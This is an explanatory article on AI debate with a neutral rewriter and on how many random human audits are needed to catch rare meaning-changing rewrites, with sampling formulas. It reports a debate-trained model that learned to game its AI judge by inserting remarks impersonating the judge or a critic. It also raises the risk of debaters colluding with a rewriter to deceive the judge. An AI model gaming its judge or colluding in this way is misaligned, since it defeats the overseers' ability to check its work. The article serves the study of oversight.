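# Random spot-check audits of AI rewrites under a fixed human review budget

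## Why rewrite a debater's arguments, and why check the rewrites?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that have more knowledge than their supervisors. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for different answers to the same question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the arguments and decides which answer wins. The proposal dates from 2018 and belongs to scalable oversight, research on how to supervise work that people cannot easily check. In many versions, the winning debater also receives a reward, and training on these rewards gradually pushes the model towards whatever wins debates.

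One proposed addition is a rewriter, another AI system that turns each debater's argument (the original) into a version in a plain, shared style (the rewrite). The judge reads only the rewrites, which is meant to keep debaters from winning on style when the other side has better evidence. But a rewrite can change an argument's meaning, and people have time to audit only a few rewrites by comparing them with their originals.

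A judge can get by with less knowledge than the debaters because the debaters do the searching. For example, one debater might claim that a software update is safe to install when the judge cannot follow the whole program. The opposing debater can follow it, and gains by pointing to the one line that lets an intruder in, so the judge has to examine only that line instead of thousands. This assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Some theory supports the assumption. In an idealised model with two perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) computations can correctly answer any question in PSPACE, a class that almost certainly contains problems no such judge could solve alone. But human judges do not behave like small error-free computers, so the assumption needs to be tested in experiments.

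### Does debate help the judge?

Studies from 2024 were encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), non-experts picked the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. AI judges were right 76% of the time after a debate and 48% without one. With a single AI adviser and no opponent, a set-up called consultancy, people were right 78% of the time and AI judges 54%. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that training debaters to win made AI judges more accurate, whereas training a lone consultant to persuade did not.

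Much of that early success came from debates in which the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate without this advantage. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge that saw both the problem and the solution decided whether the solution was correct. Compared with consultancy, the critic raised the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. In those two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling good solutions from bad, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them.

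Results are somewhat better with people as judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in all, on ten scientific and technical developments that few non-specialists know about. By design, about half of the participants began with a false belief about their topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a lone consultant barely changed it (51% before, 49% after). Even after reading a debate, people got more than four in ten answers wrong. Debate did not consistently help AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The judge's own ability seems to matter a good deal. In the debate experiment of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), judges did better as their general capability rose,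 but debaters did not.

A judge's errors matter more in training, because the model learns to produce whatever the judge rewards. At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward.) With no opponent, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks impersonating the judge or a critic. With a real critic, the judge's verdicts tracked correctness for much longer, and peak accuracy on held-out problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one.

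That result depended on a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer contributions and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length.

### Winning on style

People can be swayed by this sort of thing too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, built 68 AI-written debates from four detective stories with known culprits. In 64 of them, one side used one of four devices: jargon, logical fallacies, extra length, or anchoring, which exploits the weight people give to what they hear early. The other side's text stayed the same. Each of 369 people then judged one debate. The devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), and about half the time that side was accusing an innocent suspect. Only 30% of participants could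 say afterwards which side had used a device. Of those who could, 48% had sided with it, compared with 63% of those who couldn't.

The figure of 8.6 points probably overstates the devices' effect, because Liu and colleagues tested a manipulated debate only if it had already swayed at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it. None of the four devices had a statistically significant effect on its own. Still, the pooled effect is hard to dismiss, and the devices were fairly crude compared with what a model might learn over a long training run.

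Formatting alone can sway AI judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the simple code that produces headings, lists and bold type. The score is the share of verdicts for the formatted answer minus the share for the plain one, so a judge with no preference gets zero. Four of the five models scored between 0.40 and 0.76, and GPT-4o scored 0.10. Two human annotators judged 30 of the pairs and chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, which suggests that the formatting did not make the answers much easier to read. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

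Style is not the only thing that sways a judge. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), an AI advocate argued a legal case against a copy of itself, and only one of the two had the arguments from the real proceedings. Having those arguments made a small difference to the outcome, so content accounted for some of the persuasion. Speaking order also matters, and rewording the arguments can't remove its effect. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, staged debates on 145 subjective questions before an AI judge and found an advantage for the second speaker. Liu and colleagues' human judges tended to favor the first speaker. They were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

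### One plain style for everybody

A word limit is the simplest defence, and Kenton and colleagues found that limits of up to 150 words kept the game balanced. But they acknowledged that a critic with 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error properly, even when the explanation would help the judge. Their critic also used bold type and emphatic language at that length, so the limit did not get rid of style. A rewriter could remove the emphasis and leave room for the explanation.

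Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of the idea in *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation*. They collected solutions to 220 competition mathematics problems from four small open models, which often disagreed. For each distinct answer, they kept one solution and had a model rewrite it in a common plain style, with instructions to preserve its length, reasoning, numbers and equations. Judge models then chose among the answers, once using the original solutions and once using the rewrites. Accuracy was higher with the rewrites in eight of the 12 combinations of judge and candidate pool, the same in one and lower in three. The largest gain was 5.7 percentage points and the largest loss was 2.8.

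This is mild support for rewriting, because the judges were all AI models and the solutions they compared were not written to rebut each other. Lee and colleagues also applied their full procedure, which includes steps besides rewriting, to multi-agent debate, and accuracy improved. But in that format several models revise their answers after reading one another's, and there is no outside judge to persuade. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports a related result about AI judges that favour their own answers. Rewriting both answers in a shared style (a humorous one, in one condition) reduced one model's measured bias from 8.4% to 5.9%.

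No published experiment appears to have put a neutral rewriter between two opposed debaters and their judge, or to have measured how well human audits of such rewrites work.

### The judge now depends on the rewriter

Without a rewriter, the judge and the opponent both read the debater's own words, and the opponent has every reason to attack them. With a rewriter, the judge has to trust the rewriter to preserve the debater's meaning. A claim is pivotal if altering it could change the verdict. If the rewriter drops a qualification from a pivotal claim, the judge cannot notice without seeing the original, and a debater who argued honestly and well may still lose.

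Telling the rewriter to preserve the content does not guarantee that it will. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) contains a prompt for removing signs of authorship from sentences in peer reviews. The prompt requires the full content of each critique to be kept, but it also bans modal hedges such as "may" and "might". Those two instructions can conflict. If a debater writes that a drug may have caused the symptoms, "may" is part of the claim, and a rewriter that obeys the ban has to make a stronger claim or express the doubt another way. *Clarify, Then Focus* (2026), which concerns customer-service conversations, acknowledges that normalising statements "can lose qualifications" and that fidelity to the source needs a separate evaluation. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey, notes that critical details can also be lost when debate systems condense messages to save space.

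The devices in the detective study show that style and content can be hard to separate. Jargon is mostly style, so a rewriter can remove it. But the extra-length arguments contained an additional supporting reason, and a false dilemma is bad reasoning, which is also content. If a rewriter repairs the false dilemma without saying so, it improves the debater's case, and the judge rules on an argument the debater didn't make.

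All of this can happen by accident, but it could also happen on purpose. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* warns that advanced debaters might collaborate to deceive the judge, and a rewriter could help them, especially if it shares a model with one of the debaters. Such overlap can easily arise without any intent to deceive. Lee and colleagues' default rewriter, Qwen3-8B, also supplied candidate answers and acted as a judge in three of their four combinations of models. Nothing suggests that it favoured itself, and they report similar accuracy with other rewriters, but a debate that decides something important would need stronger grounds for trusting the rewriter.

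### A hundred audits for two thousand rewrites

Audits are one way to get those grounds. With audits included, an argument reaches the verdict in four steps:

1. A debater writes the original.
2. The rewriter produces the rewrite.
3. A random draw decides whether a person audits this rewrite. If so, the reviewer reads the two versions side by side and reports any distortion, that is, any difference in meaning.
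4. The judge reads the rewrites from both sides and gives a verdict.

Most arguments go straight from the second step to the fourth. Suppose that an organisation runs 200 debates in some period, with 10 arguments in each. The number of rewrites, N, is then 2,000. Suppose also that its reviewers can carry out 100 audits in that period. This is the review budget, B, and it gives a sampling rate of

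$$f = \frac{B}{N} = \frac{100}{2{,}000} = 5\%.$$

The idea of an audit budget comes from AI control research, where human reviewers have limited time and check only selected outputs of a model that its operators do not trust.

Hiring more reviewers would raise B only if they can do the work, and people can lose the ability to check. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of colonoscopies, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. After clinics introduced AI assistance, the detection rate in procedures without the AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so lost skill may not be the whole explanation. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that an organisation can double the hundred audits whenever it likes.

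People who run these debates will want to know whether the rewriter is reliable overall and whether a particular verdict was corrupted. Auditing 100 of the 2,000 rewrites at random gives at least a rough estimate of how often the rewriter distorts arguments, but is much less useful for judging any single verdict. The audits can cover at most 100 of the 200 debates, so at least half of the verdicts rest entirely on unchecked rewrites. In a debate that does receive an audit, the reviewer will usually have checked only one of the ten arguments.

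A very good rewriter can therefore still do damage. One that distorts only two rewrites in the whole period is faithful 99.9% of the time. But if each distortion changes a pivotal claim in a different debate, two verdicts may be wrong, and there is only a 5% chance that a reviewer will check any given one of those two rewrites.

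## What counts as a distortion, and how often do AI rewrites contain one?

Reviewers have to agree on what counts as a distortion before anyone can put a figure such as 99.9% on a rewriter's fidelity. A rewrite is faithful if it keeps every claim in the original, along with each claim's strength, conditions and role in the argument. A claim might support the conclusion, state an objection that the debater then answers, or concede a point. The rewrite can change everything else, such as vocabulary, sentence length and layout.

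Suppose two debaters are arguing about whether a hospital should install a software update. Each rewrite below distorts its original in a different way.

| Distortion | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed relation | The new version crashes less often than the old one. | The old version crashes less often than the new one. |
| Dropped condition | The update is safe if remote access is off. | The update is safe. |
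| Hardened claim | The update may have caused the crash. | The update caused the crash. |
| Omitted premise | Half the machines are old, and nobody has tested the update on old machines, so the hospital should wait. | Half the machines are old, so the hospital should wait. |
| Changed attribution | The vendor says that the flaw is gone. | Independent testers say that the flaw is gone. |

Softening is the reverse of hardening, as when "caused" becomes "may have caused". A rewriter can also add a claim that the debater never made. All of these rewrites read well on their own.

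### When is a distortion pivotal?

Most distortions probably don't change the verdict. A distorted claim is pivotal if the judge would decide differently after reading the same rewrites with that claim's original meaning restored. The restored claim has to be in the same plain style as the rest. Otherwise the comparison would mix the effect of the distortion with the effect of the debater's style.

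Judges are not perfectly consistent, so a distortion's effect is better described as a change in probability. If the judge sides with a debater with probability $p$ after reading the distorted text and $p'$ after reading the restored one, the distortion has lowered that debater's chance of winning by $p' - p$. Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* They had an AI model reword scientific claims, then asked 11 open models whether a table or figure supported each claim, repeating every question ten times. When the rewording prompt asked for a cautious tone, all 11 models became more likely to answer "supported". The increase was 1.8 to 6.2 percentage points for claims that the evidence supported and 2.4 to 9.0 points for claims that it refuted, although most of the models remained about as accurate as before.

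A distortion that shifts the judge by a few points changes the verdict only when the judge was close to undecided. Wu and colleagues' models could also look at the evidence themselves, whereas a debate judge often can't and may rely more on the wording.

These definitions are harder to apply when the original is ambiguous. "The update did not work on all the machines" could mean that it failed on some of them or on every one. A rewriter that aims for clarity may pick one reading, which counts as a distortion because a faithful rewrite keeps the ambiguity. Whether the distortion is pivotal depends on how the judge would have understood the original sentence, which the reviewer can only guess. Asking the debater what it meant won't help much, because it has an incentive to choose whichever reading helps its case.

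Changes of emphasis are also hard to classify. "The update is slow, but it is safe" and "The update is safe, but it is slow" make the same two claims at the same strength. Most readers take whatever follows "but" as the main point, so swapping the clauses changes each claim's role. But removing bold type also changes emphasis, and that is part of a rewriter's job. A workable rule is to treat emphasis as content when it shows the judge which claim the conclusion depends on. Reviewers will still disagree about some examples.

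Two changes can be harmless separately but misleading together. Suppose a debater gives two independent reasons against the update, either of which would convince the judge. The debater still wins if the rewrite drops one reason, but loses if it drops both. The restoration test detects this, because restoring either reason changes the verdict. The test fails when the judge needs both claims. For example, the debater might say that the update fails on machines made before 2015 and that half of the hospital's machines are that old. Neither fact is alarming without the other. If the rewriter drops both, the argument no longer convinces the judge, but restoring only one doesn't change the verdict, so neither would count as pivotal under the test.

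The definition therefore has to cover groups. A distorted claim is pivotal if it belongs to a set of distortions where correcting all of them would change the verdict, but leaving any one uncorrected would not. With $k$ distortions there are $2^k - 1$ sets to try, or 31 for five distortions, so nobody will run the full test during an audit, and reviewers will have to use their judgement. If the two missing facts came from different arguments in the debate, a reviewer who audits only one of those rewrites will see an omission that looks trivial.

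### "The drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits"

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars, and that "perhaps America is not ready" for them. When asked to revise the essay for grammar, Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", and that America is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently".

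The edit reversed the relation between benefits and drawbacks, removed "perhaps" and added a condition. None of these changes corrected a grammatical error. The conclusion stayed the same, so the student now appears to argue that America is not ready for self-driving cars because their drawbacks are no greater than their benefits. In a debate, an opponent could fairly point out that this makes no sense, and the judge would blame the student. If the debate were about whether America is ready, the reversed premise could easily decide the result.

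The example comes from a study by Abdulhai and colleagues, who compared students' revisions of their own essays with AI revisions of the same drafts. University students wrote the 86 essays in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and revised them in response to an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku) with five instructions: improve the essay generally, make minimal edits, correct the grammar, complete the essay, or expand it.

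The models changed the essays more than the students did and tended to push different essays in the same direction. The models also replaced more of the vocabulary. On a measure where zero means identical word frequencies, the students' revisions clustered between 0.2 and 0.3, while Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.476.

Two details of the prompts affect how well these results apply to a debate rewriter. First, the expert comments covered content as well as grammar, so even the "grammar" condition gave the models some encouragement to change the argument. When the researchers left the comments out, the measured shift from grammar edits fell from 0.033 to 0.012 for Gemini and from 0.042 to 0.013 for GPT-5 mini. Second, despite its name, the "minimal" prompt told the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length, which is close to a debate rewriter's job, and it produced much larger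 shifts than the grammar prompt.

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. The share of essays that took a neutral position was 68.9% higher among heavy users of the AI than among people without it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because heavy use was not randomly assigned. People without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let the model do the writing. The heavy users also had the model generate much of their text, whereas a rewriter in a debate starts from a finished argument.

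Neither experiment measured how many claims the models altered. The self-driving example shows that a reversal can happen under a grammar prompt, but not how often.

### Why distance between texts is weak evidence

The measured shifts in the essay study come from embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar subjects and wording usually get similar lists. The usual way to compare two lists $u$ and $v$ is cosine similarity,

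$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which equals 1 when they point in the same direction.

Comparing embeddings is a poor test of fidelity. Deleting one "not" from a 500-word argument can reverse its meaning, but the topic and nearly all of the vocabulary stay the same, so the embedding may hardly change. Making a chatty argument formal can change the embedding a lot even if every claim survives. A debate rewriter is supposed to change the style heavily without changing the meaning, so this measure is likely to flag good rewrites and miss some of the worst ones.

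*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found that 91,953 AI rewrites of scientific abstracts stayed close to their originals by cosine similarity, even though some of the numbers and capitalised terms had disappeared. The missing numbers could include evidence that would settle a debate.

More specialised scores also have trouble. *Style over Substance?* (2026) used AlignScore, an automated measure of factual consistency, to score several kinds of rewrite, including some that deliberately changed how confident the writer sounded. In one example, "is consistent with" became "would seem consistent with". Scores stayed between 0.895 and 0.982 for every kind of rewrite, so they would give a reviewer little warning that the strength of a claim had changed.

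The essay study is good evidence that models edit more heavily than students do, but finding out how often models change an argument's meaning requires comparing the texts claim by claim.

### One medical note in three

The most detailed comparison of this kind comes from medicine, where AI scribes turn a doctor-patient conversation into a draft clinical note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. AI models proposed 13,678 possible errors, and a filter for importance removed more than half of them. Two models from different developers were then told to refute every remaining error they defensibly could, and a third model settled their disagreements. After this review, 618 findings remained, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one verified failure (95% confidence interval 27.0 to 35.6).

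Some of these failures would be less likely in a real clinic. The scribes had no patient records, so they sometimes invented a name, a sex or a date. Excluding these invented details, the figure is 24.8%.

Many of the remaining failures resemble the distortions in the hospital example. One note recorded no swelling or redness, although the patient had reported both and the doctor had found them. Another turned a choice between two antibiotics into two prescriptions, and a third attributed a grandmother's cancer to the patient's mother. One product repeatedly left out the doctor's diagnosis but kept the advice based on it.

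One error fitted none of the published categories. A doctor proposed a thumb splint, immediately withdrew the idea and chose a wrist brace, but the notes from two products recorded the thumb splint as treatment given. All of these findings came from a single consultation, so the error may be rare. It still matters for debate, because debaters often state a claim in order to reject it, and a rewriter that lost the rejection would have the debater assert the claim.

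Fox and colleagues also graded the findings by severity and rated 476 of 617 as critical, meaning that the error could plausibly change clinical action or safety. This is the closest the census comes to counting pivotal distortions, but it is a poor guide to how common they are among all errors, because the earlier stages had already removed most of the unimportant ones.

The individual findings held up well when clinicians checked them. A physician among the authors upheld 20 of 21 in a blind check, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. The overall rate is much less certain because it depends on how strict the reviewer is. In a sample of 115 notes, the full panel found failures in 27.8%. One of its two main models, working alone under the same strict instructions, found them in 54.8%. The other model found them in 96.5% when it had to keep any error that a reasonable reviewer would want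 corrected.

An organisation that audits debate rewrites will face the same problem, and disagreement among its human reviewers will make it worse. It should write down what counts as a distortion before the first audit and keep that definition unchanged. Otherwise, it won't know whether a change in the distortion rate came from the rewriter or the reviewers.

Fox and colleagues work for Composo, an AI evaluation company, so they have a commercial interest in showing that AI products need evaluation. But they published their prompts and all 618 findings, so others can check their work.

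### Summaries lose more than paraphrases

Omissions made up 23.1% of the census findings but a much larger share of the errors in earlier audits. Biro and colleagues put the share at 54% for one scribe and 83% for another, Anderson and colleagues at 76.3% across five products, and Kernberg and colleagues at 86.3% for notes that ChatGPT-4 wrote from transcripts. These are shares of the errors found, not of the notes reviewed. Differences in review standards could explain much of the gap between these audits and the census. Taylor and colleagues counted notes instead of errors and found omissions in 18%, fairly close to the census's 15.4%.

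An AI scribe turns a long conversation into a short note, so it has many chances to drop something that matters. People make the same mistakes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI audit of 98 notes written by clinicians, which found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every note. In one case, "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis.

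A debate rewriter can be told to paraphrase, keeping the original's length and every claim in it, so it should lose less than a scribe, which has to choose what to drop. The medical rates are therefore probably too high for a well-designed debate rewriter, especially for omissions. That advantage shrinks if the organisation also asks the rewriter to shorten long arguments to save the judge's time. Doing so would be risky because AI checkers are poor at noticing omissions.

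### Error rates on paraphrase

Paraphrasing can also distort a text, even with recent models and strict instructions. In *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, Yang and Wang (2026) asked GPT-6 Luna to make single paragraphs of machine-learning papers more convincing to reviewers. They told it to preserve every fact, number and attribution, and to keep every hedge exactly as written. Only 70.5% of the edited paragraphs passed both automated checks, one for changes to items such as numbers and citations and the other for changes in meaning.

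Some of the rejected paragraphs may have been faithful, so the true failure rate could be below 29.5%. The checks also missed problems. One author reviewed 30 items that the main checker had accepted and a second model had rejected, and judged 13 invalid. In a separate sample of 20 edits that had passed, the same author found nothing wrong, but the sample was so small that the true share of bad edits could still be as high as 13.9%.

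Longer texts did worse. In a pilot, GPT-6 Luna rewrote whole papers 28 times, and none of the rewrites passed. The failures included altered hedges, altered claims of novelty, and confusion between what the researchers had intended and what they had achieved. This is roughly what one would expect if errors build up with length. If each paragraph had an independent 70.5% chance of passing, a ten-paragraph text would pass only about 3% of the time ($0.705^{10} \approx 0.03$). A distortion rate for debate therefore needs to be reported with the length of the text.

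The wording of the request also greatly affects how often distortions occur. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT and tracked what happened to each claim. The models weakened or narrowed 3% to 11% of the claims when asked only to polish the paragraph, and 8% to 38%, across 12 models, when asked to make it hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, had the highest rate under the peer-review request and also retracted 7.9% of the claims outright, while no other model retracted more than 1%.

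The paragraphs contained about six claims each. Even at the polishing rates of 3% to 11% per claim, between 17% and 50% of six-claim paragraphs would contain at least one softened claim if each claim were softened independently. The real share is probably lower, because softened claims are likely to cluster in the same paragraphs.

Telling the rewriter to be accurate made distortion worse in Liao and colleagues' experiments. When they asked GPT-6 Astra for a scientifically accurate paragraph, without mentioning reviewers, it added about 80% as many unsupported qualifications as it did under the peer-review prompt and retracted claims just as often. Instructions for a debate rewriter should probably resemble a request for polishing and not invite it to assess whether the debater is right.

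Some of the retractions were improvements. Two PhD students compared a sample of Astra's rewrites with the full papers and agreed that 28 of 48 changes to claims were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. They also classed far fewer changes as retractions than the AI model that had tracked the claims did, so the 7.9% figure may be too high. But in a debate, even a warranted correction is a distortion, like silently repairing a false dilemma, and training may then reward the debater for a more careful argument than the one it made.

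Softening may not affect both sides equally either. Under the peer-review prompt, Astra added most of its unsupported qualifications to paragraphs that interpreted results, and far fewer to paragraphs that listed a paper's contributions. If a debate rewriter behaved the same way, softening would hurt a debater whose case depended on explaining the evidence more than one who could just list facts.

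Human judgements of single sentences give similar numbers. Four researchers checked a sample of Wu and colleagues' reworded claims and judged that 81.8% kept the original meaning. The share was 90.0% when the model only inserted one decorative word and 74.5% when it tried to make the claim more appealing to reviewers. For some of the other rewrites, the model was asked to be cautious, so some of the changes in meaning were requested.

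None of these studies measured how many distortions were pivotal, so that share is unknown. Most of the figures are consistent with a guess that one rewrite in five contains some distortion. Suppose that one in 50 of those distorted rewrites contains a pivotal distortion. Of the 2,000 rewrites in the earlier example, 400 would then contain a distortion, and eight of those would contain a pivotal one. A hundred random audits would cover about 20 of the 400, but on average fewer than one of the eight.

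## How many rewrites must be checked to catch a rare distortion?

An organisation deciding how many audits to pay for mainly wants to know its chance of catching at least one of those eight pivotal distortions, which an average doesn't show.

### The chance of missing every distortion

For now, we assume that reviewers notice every distortion in the rewrites they audit. We also assume that every rewrite is equally likely to be audited, although an organisation could choose to check some kinds more often than others.

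Suppose that $m$ of the $N$ rewrites contain a distortion and that a random draw selects $B$ different rewrites for audit. The number of possible selections is $\binom{N}{B}$, the number of ways to choose $B$ things from $N$, and all of them are equally likely. A selection misses every distortion only if all $B$ rewrites come from the $N-m$ faithful ones, and there are $\binom{N-m}{B}$ selections like that. The detection probability is therefore

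$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-m}{B}}{\binom{N}{B}}.$$

This is easier to follow one distortion at a time. With 2,000 rewrites and 100 audits, the first distorted rewrite escapes with probability 1,900/2,000, or 95%. If it does escape, all 100 audits fall among the other 1,999 rewrites, so the second one escapes with probability 1,899/1,999, which is just under 95%. Each further distortion has a very slightly lower chance of escaping. Treating all of these chances as equal to $1-f$, where $f$ is the sampling rate, gives a shortcut:

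$$P \approx 1 - (1-f)^m.$$

With three distortions, the exact formula and the shortcut both give 14.3%. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency also approximate the exact formula when deciding how many items to examine for missing nuclear material. According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the exact formula reduces their sample by at most three items in any case relevant to their work.

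If 400 of the 2,000 rewrites are distorted, as in the earlier guess, 100 audits are practically certain to include at least one of them. With 40 distorted rewrites, the chance is 87%. It falls to 34% for the eight pivotal distortions, 14% for three and 5% for one.

These are the chances of finding at least one distortion, which is much easier than finding them all. With 40 distortions, 100 audits have an 87% chance of finding at least one, but they find only two on average, and the other 38 go on to the judge. The audits are therefore useful for discovering that the rewriter has a problem, but they do little to protect the debates containing the distortions they miss.

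### How many audits would be enough?

The shortcut can also be turned round to find the sampling rate that gives a chosen detection probability:

$$f \approx 1 - (1-P)^{1/m}.$$

The table uses a target of 95%, still with perfect reviewers. The numbers of audits come from the exact formula.

| Distorted rewrites among 2,000 | Chance that 100 audits reach at least one | Audits needed for a 95% chance | Sampling rate needed |
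|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 87% | 143 | 7% |
| 10 | 40% | 517 | 26% |
| 8 | 34% | 624 | 31% |
| 3 | 14% | 1,263 | 63% |
| 1 | 5% | 1,900 | 95% |

The last row needs no formula. To have a 95% chance of checking one particular rewrite, reviewers have to check 95% of them.

Other fields have worked out the same numbers. The European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization (EPPO) publishes sample sizes for inspecting plant shipments for pests. For a shipment of 2,000 items, its *Sampling of consignments for visual phytosanitary inspection* (2006) lists a sample of 143 for a 95% chance of finding a pest that infests 2% of the shipment (40 items), 517 for one that infests 0.5% (ten items), and 1,553 for one that infests 0.1% (two items).

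*Checking election outcome accuracy Post-election audit sampling* (2009) deals with miscounted votes and contains a method that works on a pocket calculator. It begins by pretending that auditors put each item back after checking it and may draw it again. With three distortions in 2,000 rewrites, they would need

$$t = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-3/2{,}000)} \approx 1{,}996$$

draws for a 95% chance of success. Many of those draws would be repeats, and the expected number of different rewrites among them is about $N(1-e^{-t/N})$. That comes to 1,263, the same as the exact answer.

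Which row of the table to plan for depends on how many distortions it takes to do harm. The IAEA sets its sample size by the number of defective items that would be enough for someone to acquire a significant quantity of nuclear material. A thief who can take only a little from each item has to tamper with many of them, which makes detection easier. In a debate, a single pivotal distortion may be enough to change the verdict, so anyone who cares about individual verdicts has to plan for the last row, which means checking nearly everything.

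### When reviewers miss things

Real reviewers will overlook some distortions. If a reviewer notices a distortion with probability $s$, the reviewer sensitivity, then the process catches a given distortion only if the draw selects that rewrite and the reviewer notices the problem. The chance of both is $f \times s$, so the shortcut becomes

$$P \approx 1 - (1-fs)^m.$$

If, for illustration, $s = 0.5$, the chance of catching at least one of 40 distortions with 100 audits falls from 87% to about 64%, and the chance of catching the only distortion, when there is just one, falls from 5% to 2.5%. The loss is proportionally smaller with 40 distortions because there are more chances to catch one.

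Brunner (2020) works through a similar case in *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals*, where three salamanders in a consignment of 100 carry a fungus and a skin swab detects the infection 80% of the time. His exact formula, which accounts for the chances of sampling none, one, two or all three infected animals, gives 79 swabs for a 95% chance of at least one positive result. The $fs$ shortcut also gives 79. A perfect test would require 63 swabs.

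More sampling can make up for an imperfect test in that example, but not in every case. If reviewers audit every rewrite once, the chance of catching at least one of $m$ distortions is $1-(1-s)^m$. With $s = 0.5$, that is 50% for one distortion and 87.5% for three, so no review budget reaches 95% in those rows of the table unless somebody checks the same rewrite more than once. With ten distortions the target is still reachable, but the required sampling rate is 52%, double the 26% needed with a perfect test. As *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* points out, proving that a population is free of infection would require testing every individual with a perfect test.

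The formula also leaves out false alarms. A reviewer may object to a faithful rewrite, and counting every objection as a detection would overstate how well the audits work. Brunner leaves out false positives because he expects further tests to follow any positive result. The same assumption is reasonable here if a second person checks every reported distortion, although that person's time must also be budgeted for.

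### What a hundred clean audits show

Suppose the reviewers find no pivotal distortions in the 100 audits, meaning none that could have changed a verdict. The result is "clean" only in that sense, because they would almost certainly find some minor distortions, about 20 if the earlier guess is right. This assumes that the reviewers can tell which distortions are pivotal.

Surgeons have a similar problem when they estimate the risk of a serious complication that has not yet occurred. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) looked at published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the size of the series, the results were still compatible with a risk as high as 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100.

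They used the rule of three, which the statistician Hanley had described in 1983. If an event happens with probability $p$ each time, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule for samples of more than 30, but even for a sample of 20 it gives 15%, close to the exact 14%.

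If 100 audits find no distortions, the 95% upper limit on the distortion rate is 3%. This means that if the true rate were 3% or more, a sample of 100 would be clean no more than about 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 3%.

A rate of 3% among 2,000 rewrites is 60 pivotal distortions, or 57 by the exact formula for a batch of this size. If each were in a different debate, 60 of the 200 verdicts could be wrong despite the organisation's clean audit record. This is the worst case compatible with the record, not a forecast, but it means the record provides little reassurance.

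Even if eight of the 2,000 rewrites contain pivotal distortions, a random audit of 100 will miss all eight about two times in three.

If the reviewers find one pivotal distortion in 100 audits, the upper limit rises only from 3% to about 4.7%. Learning that the problem exists is a bigger change for the organisation than this increase.

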